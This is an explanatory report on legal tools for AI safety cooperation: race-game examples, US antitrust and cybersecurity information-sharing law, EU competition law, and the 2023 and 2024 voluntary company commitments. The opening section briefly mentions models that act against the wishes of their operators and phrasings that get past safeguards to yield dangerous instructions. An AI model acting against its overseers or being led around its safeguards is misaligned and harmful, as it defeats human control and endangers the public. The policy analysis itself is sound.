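# Legal tools for safety cooperation between AI developers, governments and other organisations

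## Why safety cooperation needs legal tools

Frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, staff and investment, but they also face some of the same dangers. A model may help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, it may act against the wishes of the people running it, or someone may steal a copy of it. When something like this happens at one company, the others have good reason to want the details quickly, since they build their models in similar ways. Governments and the outside bodies that test models want the details too.

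Safety cooperation is the work that AI developers, governments and other organisations do together to find and reduce the dangers of AI. Much of it needs no legal tools, as when researchers publish papers or engineers at rival companies talk to each other. Legal tools are useful when a party wants something that goodwill can't provide, such as a promise from a rival that it can rely on, or assurance that the cooperation itself is legal. These tools range from ordinary contracts to statutes that set aside competition law for a defined purpose.

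### What the parties need from one another

The simplest form of safety cooperation is a warning. A developer that discovers a way around its model's safeguards, or notices a criminal group probing its systems, can tell its rivals so that they don't first learn of the threat through an attack. Sending a warning takes little effort, but it reveals the sender's own weaknesses.

Access to unreleased models is a bigger request. Testers who first see a model on release day cannot keep it from the public if it is dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a study of how US competition law could accommodate such work, Felstead (2025) suggests that testing only models already on the market may have been a shortcoming of the exercise.

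If companies used the same tests, a regulator or customer could compare their results. Felstead adds that joint testing can catch blind spots specific to one company.

Agreed delays are the hardest form of cooperation to secure. Felstead describes a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model, other developers are told of the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once adequate precautions are in place. Each participant gives up revenue and perhaps its place in the market, and has to trust that the others have stopped too.

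### An invented example

Suppose two rival developers, Alder and Birch, each have a new model ready and must decide whether to spend three months testing it before release. The figures are invented and show each company's expected profit from its model, in billions of dollars, after allowing for the chance of a serious accident that would drive customers away from both companies.

| | Birch tests | Birch skips testing |
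|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 3, Birch 12 |
| **Alder skips testing** | Alder 12, Birch 3 | Alder 6, Birch 6 |

If Birch tests, Alder earns 10 by testing and 12 by skipping, because skipping gives it the market to itself for three months. If Birch skips, Alder earns 3 by testing and 6 by skipping. Alder therefore skips, whatever it expects Birch to do. Birch reasons the same way, so both skip and earn 6 each, though both would have preferred the 10 they could have earned by testing.

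Askell and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the general form of this problem for AI companies. On their account a company cooperates when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is the probability it assigns to the rival's cooperating, a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone defects, and d if both defect. With Alder's figures the left side comes to 3 + 7p and the right side to 6 + 6p. Skipping is better by 3 − p, which is positive for every possible p. So trust does not rescue the situation: even if Alder were certain that Birch would test, it would do better by skipping.

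The payoffs have to change, and law is one way to change them. Liability for accidents, for instance, reduces the gain from skipping safety work. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation and liability have already made carelessness expensive for them.

Suppose Alder and Birch sign a promise to test, and anyone who skips must pay a penalty of 4 to a third party. If every breach is discovered, the payoff from skipping falls from 12 to 8 or from 6 to 2, and testing is the better choice in both cases. But testing before release happens inside the company, so a breach may go unnoticed. If a skipped test is discovered only one time in four, the expected penalty falls to 1, skipping yields 11 or 5, and it is again the better choice for both companies. A penalty above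 12 would restore the incentive to test, but the injured side would still need proof, and courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties far larger than the real loss. Askell and colleagues also note that such agreements may have no clear line between keeping them and breaking them. For example, a company might test for three weeks and describe that as thorough.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because real developers face each other again with every new model, so a company that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a continuous race of this kind between two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from zero to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end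 their profits. If both start level with safety research, they do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing once the effective risk reaches (1 − g)(α − β), where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. This threshold is roughly the growth in profit that each firm gives up by keeping pace with safety research instead of racing.

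In the model, whether firms show restraint depends on how large the risk is. Racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, and restraint is the only one when risk is high, even with no government involved. At intermediate risk both are stable, so two firms can get stuck in a race that benefits neither, and an agreement would presumably help most there. Restraint is harder to sustain if capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Unlike real developers, the firms in the model know how large the risk is. Askell and colleagues expect disagreement about the risk to make cooperation harder.

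In the simpler race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the size of the risk determines whether two players do better by both choosing safety. Without the risk of disaster, two players who always choose the unsafe option expect 68 points each, and two who always choose the safe one expect 59. Once the chance of losing everything passes about 13%, the safe pair does better, although the unsafe option remains more tempting in every round.

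People in the industry describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is testimony, not a measurement of the pressure, but the signatories include chief scientists and one chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei has since argued that having outside evaluators work inside each company is the key step in verifying any commitment on pace, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) commits Anthropic to hosting them.

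### Whom each instrument binds

The available instruments differ mainly in whom they bind and in what an injured party can do after a breach.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties that sign it | The other party can sue for damages or a court order |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nobody, in court; it records what the signatories intend | The other side can complain or withdraw |
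| Public promise | The company that makes it, mostly through its reputation | Criticism, and possibly a consumer-protection case if the promise deceived customers |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a contract, regulator or statute requires it | Loss of certification, or whatever the contract or statute provides |
| Statutory duty | Every organisation that fits the statute's definition, willing or not | Fines, orders or other penalties |
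| Legal exemption | Enforcers and plaintiffs, who lose a claim they would otherwise have | A company that strays outside the conditions loses its protection |

A legal exemption is the odd one out, since it obliges nobody to cooperate. It only removes a reason for not cooperating.

The same conduct can take several of these forms. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their pause: developers pause under public pressure but promise nothing, they sign a contract with one another, each signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, or a law requires the pause. Alder and Birch would behave the same way under all four if everybody complied. The versions differ in what happens when somebody doesn't comply and in how competition law treats them.

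An obvious weakness of voluntary instruments is that nobody enforces them. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) adds that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest participant. It prefers arrangements in which an industry writes the rules and a public agency backs them, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which works under the US securities regulator. Askell and colleagues make a similar point by comparing two older schemes. Observers generally rate the self-regulation of US nuclear operators above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. This evidence is limited because it compares only two schemes in very different industries, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of the example.

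### Sharing, reporting and response

Many of these instruments deal with information, and people often use three terms for its movement interchangeably. The distinctions below come from *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief by the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is an industry non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information under a March 2025 agreement.

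| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Ongoing, usually before harm occurs | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| **Direction** | Among all participants | One way, typically from company to authority | Varies with the incident |
| **Actors** | Companies, researchers, governments | Companies that must report; regulators and oversight bodies | The affected company's own teams, other affected parties, sometimes outside experts and agencies |
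| **Purpose** | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |

Suppose Alder finds a phrasing that gets its model to give dangerous instructions. Telling Birch about it is information sharing. If an attacker later uses the phrasing to cause serious damage, and a statute requires Alder to notify an agency within a fixed number of days, the notice is incident reporting. The engineers who block the phrasing and trace the attacker are doing incident response.

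If telling Birch about the flaw automatically triggered a legal duty to report it, Alder's lawyers would advise against telling Birch. The Forum therefore wants near-misses and early warning signs to go through voluntary channels, with precise and fairly high thresholds for compulsory reports. It argues that overly broad definitions would bury the serious cases. It also warns that a short deadline may force a company to report before it understands what went wrong, and that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to respond. These points are reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so a narrow definition suits them. The Forum itself takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to slides of the same title from a workshop that month, published by the US standards agency NIST (2026).

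### US antitrust law

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, forbids agreements and conduct that restrain competition. For rivals who want to cooperate, the provision that matters most is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Taken literally this would catch most business partnerships. The Supreme Court decided long ago that it reaches only unreasonable restraints, as the FTC's guide to the antitrust laws explains. (The FTC, or Federal Trade Commission, is one of the two federal agencies that enforce them.)

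Courts mostly judge reasonableness in one of two ways. Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning that courts condemn them by type. The standard examples are price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up a market. According to an FTC speech, once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the court gives judgment without considering its actual effects or any business justification, so good intentions are no defence. Felstead adds that courts usually treat agreements to restrict output the same way, but have made exceptions where they had little experience of an arrangement or where the product could not exist without some cooperation, as in a sports league.

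Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, examining an agreement's purpose and effects and weighing its harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Defendants have a real chance of winning under this test, but the International Center for Law & Economics, an advocacy group that favours safe harbours for businesses, complains that the test is expensive, slow and often unpredictable.

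A section 1 case requires an agreement. Felstead sees little antitrust risk for a developer that pauses entirely on its own, without any express or implied understanding with a rival. But Alder and Birch needed a mutual promise, and their promise to test for three months can also be described as an agreement between competitors to keep two products off the market. A lawsuit has now raised the question of how a court would treat such an agreement. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself.

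A criminal antitrust violation can cost a corporation $100 million, or twice the gain or loss involved if that is more, and can send an individual to prison for up to ten years. The Justice Department, the only federal enforcer that can prosecute, generally reserves criminal charges for per se offences. Civil cases are the wider risk. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, anyone injured in their business or property by a violation can recover three times the damage (treble damages), plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. A proven loss of $50 million becomes a judgment of $150 million before costs. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents or under their own states' antitrust laws, but businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC's page on enforcement.

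This range of plaintiffs matters for safety cooperation. Even if the Justice Department announces that it does not intend to challenge an arrangement, a state or a customer can still sue, and only a statute can prevent that.

Legal uncertainty can deter companies even from conduct that the courts would ultimately allow. In a passage that Brookings quotes from *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court acknowledged that cautious executives may avoid useful conduct that is close to what the law prohibits. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are permissible. Still, meetings between competitors attract antitrust scrutiny for a reason, and a few companies dominate frontier AI. Brookings wants agencies to encourage safety cooperation as long as it does not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition.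 Warnings and common tests can probably meet that condition, but an agreed delay would almost certainly affect output, which is why it raises the hardest antitrust questions.

### Other obstacles

Antitrust law gets most of the attention, but companies have other legal and commercial reasons to be wary of sharing safety information. A trade secret can lose its legal protection if the owner shares it with someone who has no duty to keep it confidential. Contracts with customers may forbid a developer to pass on the records that would explain an attack. A written warning about a flaw can be used in a later lawsuit as evidence that the company knew about it. Documents that a company gives to a government agency may fall under public-records laws such as the US Freedom of Information Act. That act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the company has to rely on the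 agency, and perhaps a court, to apply the exemption. A useful warning about a flaw in an unreleased model also reveals to competitors that the model exists, roughly what it can do, and that its release may be late.

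## Models from joint research and cybersecurity, 1984 to 2022

Congress has dealt with several of these obstacles before, in other industries. In 1984 it relaxed antitrust law for companies that do research together, and in 2015 it exempted companies from it when they warn one another about cyberattacks. Later proposals for AI borrow heavily from both statutes.

### Joint research and the 1984 Act

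Supporters of the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 argued that the threat of litigation was holding back American technology, as Felstead recalls in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). Congress extended the Act to joint production with the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, and to standards bodies in 2004.

Under the Act, courts must judge a joint venture by the rule of reason rather than treat it as per se illegal, and they must consider competition in research and development as well as in finished products. This protection applies in both state and federal antitrust cases, and the partners need not file anything to get it. If they do file a notice, they also avoid treble damages.

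Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, sign a written agreement to build a shared set of safety tests. They then have 90 days to notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their names and the venture's nature and objectives. Within 30 days of receiving the notice, one of the agencies must publish a short version in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The limit on damages starts on publication, or after the 30 days if neither agency publishes the notice. The rest of the filing is exempt from public-records requests. If a third developer joins, the venture has 90 days to report the change.

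From then on, anyone who sues over the conduct described in the notice can recover only their actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous claim must pay the defendants' legal fees. But the agencies can still challenge the venture after the partners file the notice, and the partners cannot cite the agencies' silence in court as evidence that the venture is lawful.

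Partners in a production venture must also disclose their nationality and that of whoever controls them. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of joint venture* and the section that follows it, they qualify for the limit on damages only if their main facilities are in the United States and any foreign owner comes from a country that treats American companies equally in such ventures.

A standards body files within 90 days of starting work on a standard. The protection covers the body but not a company that sends engineers to the committee and stands to profit from the standard. An AI developer that helped write a testing standard could therefore still face treble damages if a court found the work broke antitrust law.

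The Act's definition of a joint venture leaves a more serious gap for AI safety. The definition covers experiments, testing, and the exchange and analysis of research information, so Alder and Birch's shared tests would probably qualify. It excludes agreements that restrict the production or marketing of products from outside the venture, as well as most limits on the partners' other research. A promise to hold back two separately developed models for three months therefore falls outside the Act and gets neither the guaranteed rule of reason nor the limit on damages.

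Another problem is that only a written agreement can start the notification process. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article by supporters of a new exemption for AI, points out that research on AI risks moves too fast for formal contracts. An engineer who finds a flaw that also affects a rival's model needs to be able to call the rival the same day.

### The safety zones of 2000

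Companies that the 1984 Act did not cover could look to the federal agencies for guidance. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, their first joint guidelines to cover a broad range of agreements between rivals. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyse a collaboration and set out two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not bring a case except in extraordinary circumstances.

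Waste360's *A Cozy Competition*, a guide for waste companies, summarises the thresholds. The general zone covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The research and development zone applied if at least three independently controlled research efforts, besides the collaboration, were able and motivated to do similar work. Neither zone covered agreements that were per se illegal.

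Frontier developers would have had trouble using the general zone, because any two of the leading companies could easily exceed 20% of the market for the most capable models. The research zone looks more promising because it depended on how many capable rivals remained outside the collaboration. Alder and Birch could have pooled their research on safeguards if three other developers were equipped to do the same kind of research. But both zones favoured collaborations that left many competitors out, whereas a warning system or a common test becomes more useful as more developers join. An arrangement that included every leading developer would have fallen outside both zones.

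The guidelines bound neither the courts nor private plaintiffs, and the agencies withdrew them in December 2024.

### Sector information-sharing centres

Companies defending against cyberattacks needed a faster way to cooperate than a research venture. In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged the industries that run critical infrastructure, such as banking and electricity, to set up centres for exchanging warnings. Financial companies launched theirs the following year.

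A bank that notices a new kind of attack sends the technical details to its centre. Analysts there compare them with other reports, remove the bank's name if it wants to stay anonymous, and send a warning to the other members. A rival can then block the attack without learning who suffered it first. Anonymity makes it less risky for a company to reveal its own weaknesses.

The legal definition of these bodies is loose. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an "information sharing and analysis organization" can be any formal or informal collaboration, public or private, that gathers, analyses and voluntarily shares information about the security of critical infrastructure. That information includes assessments of a system's vulnerability, so members can discuss a weakness before anyone has exploited it. But the definition contains no antitrust exemption, and lawyers for the members of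 a banking centre worried because those members are still competitors exchanging confidential information.

### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing of threat information. According to Just Security, the agencies had found that lawyers were telling companies that sharing such information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns.

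Lawyers remained cautious after the statement because states and customers could still sue. Congress removed this risk twenty months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Just Security concedes that the Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed. On this account, its main benefit was certainty, which lawyers need to let engineers call their counterparts without a long review.

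The Act lets companies share two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a software vulnerability, a way of getting past a security control, or the harm an attack has caused. A defensive measure is a technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. The term excludes techniques that damage somebody else's system without consent, so the Act does not allow companies to hack their attackers in response.

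The sharing must be intended to protect an information system, or the data on it, from a threat or vulnerability. Before sending an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. It can do this by reviewing the material or filtering it with software. Recipients must respect any lawful restrictions the sender places on the information.

The antitrust exemption in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* covers private companies when they exchange indicators and defensive measures, or help each other prevent an attack, investigate it or repair the damage. *Protection from liability* and neighbouring sections deal with most of the other reasons companies are reluctant to share.

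| Obstacle | What the Act provides | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust claims | Sharing or helping for a cybersecurity purpose is not a violation | Price fixing, market division, boycotts, and exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans |
| Lawsuits over the sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss them | The company must have followed the Act, and claims about the attack itself can continue |
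| Public-records requests | Government agencies must withhold the shared information | It covers only indicators and defensive measures |
| Loss of trade secrets or legal privilege | Giving information to the federal government waives neither | With other companies, the sender has to rely on the restrictions it sets |
| Use by regulators | Governments may not use the information to take action against lawful activity | It may inform rules on the security of information systems |
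| Contracts with customers | No relief | Existing and future contracts remain in force |

A company that shares information with the federal government generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security to be protected from lawsuits. The U.S. Code allows federal agencies to use the information only for cybersecurity, protecting children, responding to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes, including identity theft and espionage.

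The scheme is voluntary. The Act creates no duty to share or to act on a warning, and the government may not require sharing as a condition of a contract or grant.

How far the Act applies to AI safety depends on what counts as a cybersecurity threat. If someone tries to steal a copy of Alder's model from its servers, Alder can tell Birch how the thief got in. Alder would be wise to leave out the model's release date, which looks like a future competitive plan. It is less clear whether the Act covers sharing a phrase that gets the model to explain how to make a pathogen, because the phrase endangers the public but may not affect the security of Alder's computers.

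The Act may not cover distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, so its application may depend on whether the copier also used stolen accounts or broke into a system. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the existing text covers relevant research shared between frontier developers, but would prefer an express provision. A Just Security article considers the Act too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover current AI risks. The Act's definitions better support the second view, except where the threat is to a developer's own systems.

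### Whether the 2015 Act is still in force

The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026 but expires after 11 December unless Congress renews it. Congress originally gave it ten years, to 30 September 2025, and has since passed short extensions.

CISA 2015 first lapsed during the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025. The deal that ended the shutdown revived it until the end of January 2026, then it lapsed again for a few days. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the law President Trump signed on 3 February restored it retroactively from the original expiry date. In September, another stopgap funding law extended it into December. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the main obstacle to a longer renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who wants it to address his concerns about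 free speech.

Industry wants to end this cycle. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) describes a letter in which 35 business associations support the House's annual defence bill, which would extend the Act through 2035. The Senate's version stalled in July, when a vote to open debate failed 50 to 46. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) confirms the December deadline.

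On 2 December, congressional negotiators were still working on a funding package to run into late March. They had not decided whether to attach the defence bill to it, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*.

AI has increased the harm that another lapse of the Act would do. The Treasury Department runs a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which companies and government agencies find and fix software vulnerabilities in response to AI-driven threats. Industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections and would be fundamentally at risk without them.

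### How much sharing the Act produced

The Act requires the government to report how many indicators it receives through the Homeland Security channel. These counts do not measure the Act's full effect, because they leave out what companies send directly to one another. They also do not show how much companies would have shared without legal protection.

Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies in this field, says that organisations shared more information over the decade, often relying on the Act. Its main example is the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. Companies worked with the FBI and other agencies to contain the intruders in the United States, and their collaboration led to information reaching 80 other countries. The firm may be right that the Act enabled a stronger response, but companies under attack by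 a foreign state have strong reasons to cooperate anyway.

The lapse in late 2025 was a rough natural experiment, and it gives less support to the Act's advocates. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the lapse appears to have had a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection, or found that their existing contracts were enough for a few weeks, so a short lapse is a poor guide to a permanent one. Still, it is some reason to doubt that sharing would collapse without the exemption, at least among companies already in the habit of sharing, though AI developers have had much less time to form that habit.

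### Early legal analysis of AI cooperation

Before anyone proposed an exemption for AI, a few lawyers considered how far developers could cooperate under existing law. In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, O'Keefe starts from the usual rule that an agreement between competitors not to make a product is a boycott and therefore per se illegal. He then looks for an exception in how courts treat the professions. Doctors, lawyers and engineers write standards that restrict competition among themselves, and in some opinions the Supreme Court has judged such standards under the rule of reason, where a similar agreement between ordinary businesses would have been per se illegal.

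O'Keefe identifies three conditions for judging a professional standard under the rule of reason. A professional body must issue the standard, the standard must not directly affect prices or output, and it must try to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the quality of the work. A body for AI engineers, comparable to the American Medical Association, could plausibly meet these conditions with an ethical rule against building unsafe AI. O'Keefe says there is a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason, but he does not predict that the engineers would win.

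The condition about output looks like the hardest to meet, since the rule is meant to stop some systems from being built. Companies could also hire engineers who had not joined the body. Reaching the rule of reason might not help much. According to Just Security, public safety arguments do badly there too, because the test weighs effects on competition.

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen forms of cooperation under EU competition law, from exchanging information to sharing windfall profits. Most leading developers also have to obey this law, because it applies to any foreign company with customers in the EU. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and private claims can exceed the fine. The European Commission imposed no fine in a case against Mastercard, but a later British claim on behalf of 46 million consumers sought £14 billion.

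The main provision is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and other coordinated conduct that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include limits on production and on technical development, the second of which is significant for AI. If an agreement restricts competition by its object, a regulator does not have to prove an actual effect on the market. This resembles the American per se rule, except that even such an agreement can in principle qualify for an exemption.

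Article 101(3) contains the exemption, and an agreement has to meet all four of its conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- It does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

One of the arrangements Hua and Belfield discuss is the Assist Clause, a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically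 valuable work.

Hua and Belfield treat this as a long-term measure, which a company would agree to now and carry out much later. They accept that it could effectively require OpenAI to shut down, but argue that the extreme risks of advanced AI can justify the sacrifice. They say companies can lawfully reduce the competition risk of any such arrangement by designing it to stay outside Article 101(1) or by relying on the exemption in Article 101(3).

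OpenAI can most easily stay outside Article 101(1) while it acts alone. It published the promise on its own initiative, and a company may normally leave a market whenever it likes. "Assisting" another project is harder to keep outside the article, because that project would presumably have to accept the help, and OpenAI expects in its charter to make "case-by-case agreements". Felstead makes this point about section 1 of the Sherman Act, and it also applies to Article 101(1).

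A regulator could describe an agreement between the two sides as one developer leaving the market by arrangement with its rival. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a comparable plan in the Irish beef industry, which had too much processing capacity. Processors that stayed in business were going to pay others to leave. The Court held that the plan restricted competition by its object, even though the industry presented it as the remedy for a crisis.

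OpenAI would then have to rely on the exemption. It could argue that a safer route to advanced AI counts as technical progress and that the public shares in the benefit, although regulators are more used to hearing about cheaper or better products. To show that the agreement is indispensable, it would have to explain why it couldn't help with safety while continuing to compete. The agreement might meet the condition on eliminating competition if several other developers were close behind. But the clause takes effect when one project is close to building a system that could put it far ahead of everyone, and OpenAI might then be its only serious rival.

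Even an agreement that satisfied Article 101 might need a separate review under merger rules, for instance if OpenAI transferred its staff and computers to the other project. Hua and Belfield conclude that the forms of cooperation they study should avoid serious competition problems if they are carefully structured. This is more plausible for information exchange and common standards than for the Assist Clause. The clause may also never take effect, because, as Felstead observes, the charter gives no measurable test for which projects are "value-aligned" or when one is "close" to success, which leaves OpenAI free to decide that no rival has ever qualified.

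## Public promises by AI companies, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 and May 2024, governments persuaded groups of AI companies to make promises about their current work, whereas the Assist Clause is one company's promise about a situation that may never arise.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), cover tests for dangerous abilities, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated images and sound, and public reports on each major model. They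 also cover research on social harms and the use of AI against problems such as cancer.

In the second commitment, the companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month.

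Under this wording, a company can plausibly say that it is working toward sharing after holding a few meetings about it. According to the text, the forum "can" help members exchange information on threats, but nobody promised that it would.

The companies said they would start immediately and continue until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. They set no deadlines, and Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. At first, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a developer whose models were weaker than the leaders' could have released all of them without being bound by those promises. In September the White House fixed this for the new signatories by applying the promises to any model more powerful than the company's own previous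 best.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen organisations signed the next set of promises on 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Nine of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had already signed the White House text. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

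The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set a deadline this time. Each company had to publish a safety framework, its written plan for dealing with severe risks, by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework has to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what the company will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

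That amounts to a promise to pause. Each company makes it about its own models and chooses its own thresholds, so it looks much less like an agreement between competitors than the coordinated pause Alaga and Schuett proposed.

The Seoul text is weaker than its predecessor on sharing with rivals. It repeats the phrase "to work toward information sharing" but doesn't specify with whom, and it includes no promise to join a forum. It is more specific about governments. When details are too sensitive to publish, companies should still share them with trusted parties, including their home governments (those of the countries where they are headquartered), "as appropriate". Anthropic would therefore share with the US government and Zhipu with the Chinese government, while the British and South Korean hosts are guaranteed very little.

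Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

### What happens when a company breaks its promise

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, signs both texts and then skips the promised tests. Birch cannot sue, because it has no contract with Alder, and the governments that collected the signatures have no penalty to impose. Anyone who wants to enforce the promise has to argue that an existing area of law covers it.

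Consumer protection law is the best candidate for enforcing these promises. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, argued that the FTC could use section 5 against a company that broke the White House commitments. Executives had made the promises in public, and several companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, such as the old US–EU Safe Harbor for personal data. It judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so a few hedging words may not protect the company from liability.

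The firm concedes that many of the commitments are vague, and that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements. It gives testing and public reporting as examples of promises specific enough to enforce. Promises to share information would be harder to enforce, because the FTC would need to show that a false statement was likely to affect consumers' choices, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker warns rivals about security flaws.

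Enforcement also depends on what the FTC chooses to pursue. In 2023 it ordered OpenAI to hand over its public statements about the accuracy, limitations and risks of its products (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*), but no publicly known case has followed. By July 2026 the agency had a different concern, and proposed to treat a company as deceptive if it secretly steers a model's answers towards ideological or other aims that users would not expect (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*). Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that this may leave companies unsure how to keep their own responsible-AI commitments. A company that adjusts its model to avoid harmful bias, a subject of the White House text, might have to disclose the adjustment or risk a deception claim.

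US securities law also forbids false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors, so a shareholder could sue a developer that claimed to have run tests it never ran. The shareholder would generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused a financial loss. Courts often dismiss general assurances such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague for an investor to rely on. A promise about the future is also not fraudulent merely because the company later changes its mind.

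A customer can avoid some of these problems by putting the promise in a contract. A hospital that buys access to Alder's model could insist on a clause requiring the promised tests before each upgrade. But the hospital needs enough bargaining power to get the clause, and standard terms usually cap the seller's liability and exclude promises made elsewhere. If Alder breaks the clause, the hospital can normally recover only its own losses. Members of the public who would suffer in a serious accident are not parties to the contract.

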